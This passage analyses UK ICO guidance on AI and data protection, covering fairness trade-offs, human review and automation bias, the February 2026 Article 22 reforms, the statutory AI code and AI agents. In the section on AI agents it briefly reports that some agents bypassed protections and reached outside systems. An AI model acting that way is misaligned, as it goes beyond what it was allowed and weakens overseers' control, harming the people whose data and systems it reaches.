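The minimum levels were the most useful part, because they could rule out every option. The privacy axis was the weak part. Accuracy can be measured in a unit, but the ICO suggested judging privacy by factors such as the amount of data, its sensitivity and the number of people affected. Someone has to combine these into one position on a scale, and different people might draw different curves.

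After the consultation, the ICO dropped the graph and the minimum levels but kept most of the surrounding procedure. Organisations should still identify conflicts when they design or buy a system, look for technical ways to reduce them, make someone accountable for the final choice, and review it regularly. The ICO still mentions mathematical methods that maximise accuracy while limiting measured discrimination, but warns that privacy and fairness are hard to express as numbers. It changed the main heading to "competing interests" but kept the term "trade-offs" in the subheading below it.

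### Can an organisation balance interests without trading away the law?

The ICO says organisations cannot trade away their legal duties, and in Annex A it applies this rule to fairness, so they cannot simply give up fairness for statistical accuracy. This looks contradictory because the ICO also accepts that making a model's outcomes more equal may cause more errors.

Much of the apparent conflict between these duties disappears because what each one requires depends on the circumstances. Data minimisation allows an organisation to hold as much data as it needs for its purpose, but no more. If a bank can show that extra records about a minority would make its model fairer to them, the ICO thinks using the records is likely to be appropriate. This is consistent with data minimisation because the bank's need for the data helps determine how much it may hold. Similarly, a system has to be accurate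 enough, and any harm it does has to be justified. Balancing these considerations helps establish what the law requires, and an organisation is free to choose among the systems that meet those requirements.

A change in wording supports this reading. The draft told organisations to be ready to halt a system if they could not achieve an "appropriate trade-off" between data protection requirements. The guidance now says they must be ready to halt it if they cannot find a balance that ensures compliance.

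The organisation decides, at least at first, how much accuracy is "enough" and how much data it "needs", so one that already favours a system can set both standards at whatever level that system reaches. An auditor can ask for the reasons in writing, but has no figure to check them against. The draft's minimum levels would have given some protection if managers had to set them before seeing the results, but the ICO did not ask for that.

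### The March 2023 revision

The ICO revised its *Guidance on AI and data protection* on 15 March 2023 in response to industry's request for clearer requirements on fairness. According to the guidance, the revision also supported the government's plan to build fairness into its "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation. The ICO split the old part on lawfulness, fairness and transparency into a separate chapter for each principle, and moved statistical accuracy to a chapter on the accuracy principle. This move is slightly unfortunate, because the ICO had carefully distinguished statistical accuracy from the accuracy principle and still treats statistical accuracy as mainly a matter of fairness.

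The new fairness chapter links the principle to eleven other parts of data protection law, from DPIAs and lawful bases to security and individual rights. Keeping data for longer than necessary, for example, is also unfair. This gives compliance staff a useful list. But if almost any breach of the law is also unfair, the principle does little to help the lender with two groups of applicants choose between error parity and equal calibration.

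The ICO also added material on inferences, which are details that a system works out about people. A model may group people who are similar in some way into an "affinity group", then treat each member according to a prediction about the group. The ICO's *How do we ensure lawfulness in AI?* states that data protection law applies when an organisation links such a prediction to a particular person, even if the training data contained nothing about that person.

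In 2023, whether an inference about a sensitive matter was special category data depended on how certain it was and whether the organisation had drawn it deliberately, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's *ICO issues updated guidance on AI and data protection*. In October 2024 the ICO stopped treating certainty as a relevant factor, though it said its underlying policy had not changed. Under the lawfulness chapter, the test is now whether the organisation meant to draw the inference or to treat someone differently because of it. But in the fairness chapter the ICO requires a legal condition even for unintentional inferences. An employer whose CV tool has accidentally learned to detect ethnicity would therefore need a condition under the fairness chapter but not under the lawfulness chapter.

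### Annex A and the life of a system

Annex A, which was new, follows an AI system through eight stages, from the first plan to its retirement. It improves on the draft mainly by starting before there is any data. For example, an employer that wants to predict who will be a "good employee" cannot observe that quality directly, so it uses substitutes such as performance reviews or sales. If managers have rated some groups unfairly, the model will predict the managers' opinions, and a fairness measure that treats those reviews as correct will not reveal the problem.

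Later stages bring other risks. A lender might find that its model links creditworthiness to correct capital letters in application forms, which would penalise people with dyslexia. A facial recognition system with an overall error rate of 10% might do far worse for minorities, so the ICO recommends testing each group separately. It also recommends testing combinations of groups, because a system might treat women and black people acceptably on average and still fail black women. After launch, organisations should keep monitoring results for each group. The law firm Dechert's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the ICO's work with employers found a need for better monitoring for bias.

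The annex is less reliable on the mathematics. It treated precision as another name for specificity, which is the share of actual negatives that a system correctly rejects. In the loan example, precision is 90% for both groups, but specificity is 60% for group A and 96% for group B. The annex also advised that a medical system might favour precision to avoid false negatives, but recall is the measure that falls as a system misses more patients.

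The annex made a similar mistake with two fairness measures. Equality of opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. Equalised odds also requires that people who would default have the same chance of approval in every group. The annex instead described the extra requirement as an equal chance of refusal for people who would repay, which equality of opportunity already guarantees. The improved loan model approved 90% of good payers in both groups, but 40% of defaulters in group A and 10% in group B, so it would pass the annex's version of equalised odds and fail the standard one.

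## What counts as human review, and how is the law changing?

Fairness measures compare groups, so they do little for an individual applicant whom a CV tool has wrongly rejected. She needs a person to review her case. Whether she has a legal right to that depends on how much a person was involved in the original decision. The law changed in February 2026, but the ICO's earlier work on what makes human review worthwhile is still useful.

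### When does a human check count?

An employer can let an AI system make decisions, or use it to advise a recruiter who makes them. The ICO warned in the 2020 draft that the rules on automated decisions still apply if an employer has someone rubber-stamp the system's recommendations. Reviewers have to check each recommendation, weigh it against other evidence, and have the authority and competence to reject it.

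The ICO thought recruiters' review was arguably not meaningful enough if they saw only the data that the tool had already used. It suggested dividing the work so that, for example, the tool counts years of experience and the recruiter judges how well the applicant writes. Recruiters might also speak to the applicant. The ICO was right to say "arguably", because a recruiter who has only the CV can still notice that the tool has misread it.

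The amount of work also differs. An employer that wants to stay outside the rules on solely automated decisions must have a person take a meaningful part in every decision. Binns and Gallo explained in 2019 that if the system decides alone, a person has to step in only when someone asks. For an employer with 5,000 applicants, that could mean a few dozen reviews instead of 5,000.

Binns and Gallo expected many of these challenges to be valid, for two reasons. Some people are outliers, whose circumstances differ from anyone's in the training data. Others are harmed by a choice the developers made, such as grouping ages into bands like 20 to 39, when narrower bands might have produced quite different predictions. Such a choice may go unquestioned until an applicant complains.

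### Why reviewers defer to the system

People tend to see mathematical systems as objective and to trust them regardless of their accuracy. This tendency, called automation bias, leads reviewers to stop using their own judgement. The ICO did not think training alone would prevent it. It wanted organisations to plan for human review from the design stage and to test the interface with the staff who would use it.

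Reviewers may also not understand an output well enough to disagree with it. The ICO suggested three tests of whether reviewers can interpret a system: they should be able to predict how its output would change with different inputs, identify the inputs that mattered most, and recognise when the output might be wrong. Reviewers will pass these tests more easily with a model that uses two or three familiar details than with one that combines hundreds.

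A technique called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanation) builds a simple model that imitates the complicated system on cases similar to the one under review. It can expose errors, but the ICO warned that it does not show the system's real logic and can mislead. Confidence scores are a simpler aid, since reviewers can use them to spend more time on cases with low scores.

The applicant has the same difficulty. If a tool combines hundreds of details in a complex way, she cannot easily tell which to object to. Binns and Gallo treated explanation and human review as parts of one safeguard because people may be unable to contest a system that is too complex to explain.

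### Training, authority and monitoring

The ICO asked organisations to teach reviewers how the system works, how often it could be wrong, and which factors they should consider for themselves. Reviewers should be able to explain why they accepted or rejected an output. They also need to know that nobody will penalise them for overruling one, which the ICO thought depended on the organisation's culture as well as its policies. The ICO's controls included working out how long a proper review takes, because a recruiter who has to rush will probably agree with most of the scores.

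Organisations should monitor how often reviewers disagree with the system, and why. If reviewers routinely agree and cannot show that they made a real assessment, the decisions may count as solely automated, however the company labels them. But a high rate of agreement proves little by itself, since reviewers should agree with a good system most of the time. The ICO's best control was "mystery shopping", in which the organisation slips in misleading data to see whether a reviewer, such as a recruiter, accepts answers they would reject if they were really assessing them.

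The organisation should also record every decision, any challenge to it and the result. If staff regularly overturn decisions, the organisation should correct the system, and suspend it if the mistakes are serious or frequent enough. The ICO acknowledged that reviewers may need to look at more personal data to check an output, and that they can bring back the human biases that automation was supposed to reduce.

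### From prohibition to permission

Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the old text, which allowed such decisions if they were necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

Section 80 of the 2025 Act, in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*, replaced this with four articles under the heading *Automated individual decision-making*:

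- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person.
- Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use special category data.
- Article 22C sets out the safeguards.
- Article 22D lets the government make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect.

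The lawyer Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law has gone from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

Suppose the CV tool rejects an applicant before any recruiter has opened her application, and losing the chance of the job affects her significantly.

| | Rejection on 4 February 2026 | Rejection on 5 February 2026 |
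|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Lawful if the employer has a lawful basis and provides the safeguards |
| Grounds for the decision | Necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or explicit consent | Other lawful bases too, including legitimate interests |
| If the tool used her health data | One of the exceptions, plus explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest plus a contractual need or legal authority |
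| What she can ask for | A human to intervene, a chance to give her views and contest the result | The same, and the employer must give her information about the decision |

The main change is in the legal grounds the employer can rely on. Under the old law, it would have struggled to show that her consent was free, and would have had to argue that it could not deal with so many applications any other way. It can now rely on its legitimate interest in quicker hiring, provided that interest outweighs the effect on her. If the tool used her health data, her position is much the same as before. If a recruiter had properly considered her application before rejecting it, neither the old rules nor the new ones would apply.

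### The draft guidance of March 2026

The ICO published its first detailed reading of the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026. This draft updates separate guidance on automated decisions and applies to tools that organisations buy as well as those they build. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), the ICO expects an active review before a decision takes effect, rather than a token sign-off. This is close to its position in 2020, although "meaningful human involvement" is now a test in the legislation.

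The draft's new section on the safeguards deals separately with what organisations must tell people under the right to be informed, what they must provide when someone asks for their data, and what they must explain about a decision. The rejected applicant should therefore know beforehand that software may decide her application, and find out enough afterwards to challenge the result. She might send a certificate the tool had missed, ask a recruiter to look at it, and contest the rejection. These are separate rights, so an employer that offers only a comment box has not met them all.

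The consultation, which also asked about the draft's costs to organisations, closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). The ICO had planned to publish the final version that summer. It had apparently not done so by mid-November, when its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on AI in online advertising, listed "forthcoming" guidance on AI and automated decisions among its next steps.

### What employers were actually doing

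On the same day as the draft, the ICO published *Recruitment Rewired*, a study of about 30 employers that it carried out between March 2025 and January 2026. The study looked at how employers use recruitment tools, whereas the ICO's 2024 audits had covered the companies that sell them.

According to Arnold & Porter, many of the employers that relied on automated tools were probably making solely automated decisions without properly telling candidates. Several did not realise or acknowledge that they were making such decisions. The law firm Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* adds that the ICO found significant gaps in compliance, including at organisations that claimed to have human review.

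This is useful evidence that the problem the ICO described in 2020 is real. But 30 employers are too few to show how common it is, and the word "probably" reflects the ICO's judgement of their processes. The study ended just before the new articles took effect, so it cannot show whether employers behave better under them.

### Is the more permissive law an improvement?

The government thought the old rules were too complex and wanted to remove unnecessary hurdles while keeping strong safeguards, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. Automated decisions can be faster and more consistent than human ones, especially when there are many to make. The old law also gave employers a reason to keep a token human reviewer, because a recruiter who clicked "approve" seemed to take the decision outside Article 22. Candidates then got neither a real review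 nor the article's safeguards. Employers that can lawfully automate decisions have less reason to use token reviewers.

An employer still has some reason to appoint a token reviewer, because the safeguards cost money and apply only when no person is meaningfully involved. In *Briefing*, a paper for the campaign group Open Rights Group, delli Santi (2025) argued that the bill removed important protections and that Article 22 rights should also cover partly automated decisions. Employers would then gain nothing from a token reviewer, but the duties would also apply to a great many ordinary decisions in which software plays some part, which is a serious drawback for small firms.

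Another objection is that the new law protects people mostly after a decision has been made. Under Article 22, an organisation had to find an exception before it could automate a decision. Now a job applicant has to find out that software rejected her, understand why, and complain. The ICO's study suggests that applicants often don't find out, because many employers were not informing them properly. Critics also disliked Article 22D because it could let a minister change what "meaningful" means without a new Act.

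The law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* calls the changes, together with looser rules on reusing data to develop AI, the most material divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. An employer that hires in both London and Paris, for example, may have to apply the stricter EU rule in Paris alone or in both offices.

The permissive approach seems defensible for decisions that are easy to reverse, as long as people know about them. It is a poor fit for job rejections, because the employer may have filled the post before anyone reviews the complaint.

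### The statutory code

A statutory instrument (a form of secondary legislation), SI 2026/425, requires the ICO to write a code of practice on the use of personal data in developing and using AI and in automated decision-making. The code will have more legal force than the ICO's guidance. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* reports that ministers made the regulations on 16 April 2026 and that they came into force on 12 May.

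The code must include guidance on children's personal data. It will not cover the intelligence services, and the expert panel that reviews it may not consider national security. The regulations do not define AI. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, told a parliamentary committee that there was no single agreed definition and that the ICO could decide which issues to include, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026).

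Murray also described codes of this kind as authoritative but non-binding. But Arnold & Porter regard the code as imposing a materially different level of obligation from ordinary guidance, because courts must take it into account where it is relevant and the ICO must have regard to it in enforcement. An employer does not break the law merely by departing from the code, but it may have to justify itself to a judge who must consider the code. No such rule applies to the 2020 guidance or its 2023 revision. If the employer has broken the underlying law, the maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

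Arnold & Porter expect the code to take effect in 2027, but that date may slip, as earlier ones have. The ICO had promised to consult on its automated decisions guidance by the end of 2025. Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* reported that the ICO had moved this to the winter, and the ICO published the draft at the end of March.

In May 2026 the ICO (2026) promised guidance on AI agents, help for consumers and a new AI strategy, in addition to the code. Carey reports in *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice* that the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, wrote to the Technology Secretary announcing a resource to help small firms and public bodies check off-the-shelf AI tools before buying them. Horizon had raised the problem of checking such tools in its response to the 2020 draft.

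### Which parts of the older guidance still stand?

Until the code arrives, organisations have to read guidance written for the old law alongside the new articles. Most of that guidance is still usable. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that in October 2026 the ICO named "Guidance on AI and data protection" as one of the documents it was using as a basis for its work on agents.

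| Subject of the 2020 and 2023 guidance | Position now |
|---|---|
| Automation bias, interpretability, and the training and authority of reviewers | Still good advice, and relevant to the test in Article 22A |
| Solely automated decisions as a prohibition with three exceptions | Out of date since 5 February 2026 |
| Human intervention and the right to contest a decision | Still required, now under Article 22C |
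| Reusing personal data to develop AI | Needs checking against the looser 2025 rules |
| DPIAs, security, data minimisation and fairness | Still the working guidance |

An organisation that relied on the old text about Article 22 would look for an exception it may no longer need, which would waste time but do applicants little harm. It would be worse to assume that human review no longer matters now that the general ban has gone, because review is one of the conditions of the new permission.

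### Where general-purpose AI does not fit

The ICO's 2020 draft concentrated on machine learning models that classify people or make predictions about them. A CV tool of that kind performs one task and produces a score that a recruiter can compare with the CV. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can summarise the CV, draft the rejection email and do many other things that their developers never specifically planned. This makes review harder in a new way, because a recruiter might read every word of an AI-written summary and still not notice that it left out a qualification.

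It is also less clear who is responsible when a company uses a model through a developer's service. The company may have little control over how the model handles data, because the developer made the important choices earlier. In its response to a consultation on generative AI, the ICO suggested that the company and the developer might be joint controllers, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response*. This would give the company a formal share of responsibility, but not necessarily any influence over the developer.

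In 2025 the ICO began supervising AI developers directly. It chose 11 based on risk, UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). In October 2026 it announced that ten of them, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had made or promised changes, such as clearer information about training data and better ways for people to use their rights. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, because it had opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

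Some of these changes are still promises, and the ICO is checking whether the companies keep them. The ICO also said that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with UK data protection law, and raised the problem with the government. One difficulty is that developers who collect text from the web are likely to pick up sensitive data, such as details of people's health or religion. Jameson explains in *Mind the gap* that none of the legal conditions for using such data fits model training neatly.

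The right to erasure is also difficult to apply to trained AI models. A developer can delete a web page from its training set, but a model it has already trained contains no separate record of that page to erase. Blocking answers about a person hides the information without removing it from the model. In 2020 the ICO accepted that people's rights to see, correct or erase data might be "difficult or impossible" to fulfil when a model held it by accident. According to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, the ICO still regarded removal from a trained model as an open problem in October 2026.

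### AI agents

The question of human review also arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision. According to Stan, the ICO contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said an agent's autonomy was no excuse for poor compliance.

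On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence, which ran until 20 November. The 37-page document covers six themes: security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation, and lawful processing. According to Rijo, the ICO set out what it already expects on each theme and where it wants evidence. The ICO will use the answers in its guidance and in the statutory code.

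The older advice assumes that a reviewer can see the decision. Suppose an employer's AI agent searches for candidates, contacts some of them, ranks the replies and books interviews. A manager might examine the final shortlist carefully, but she would learn nothing about the people the agent never contacted. To review those decisions, she would need a log of whom the agent passed over and why.
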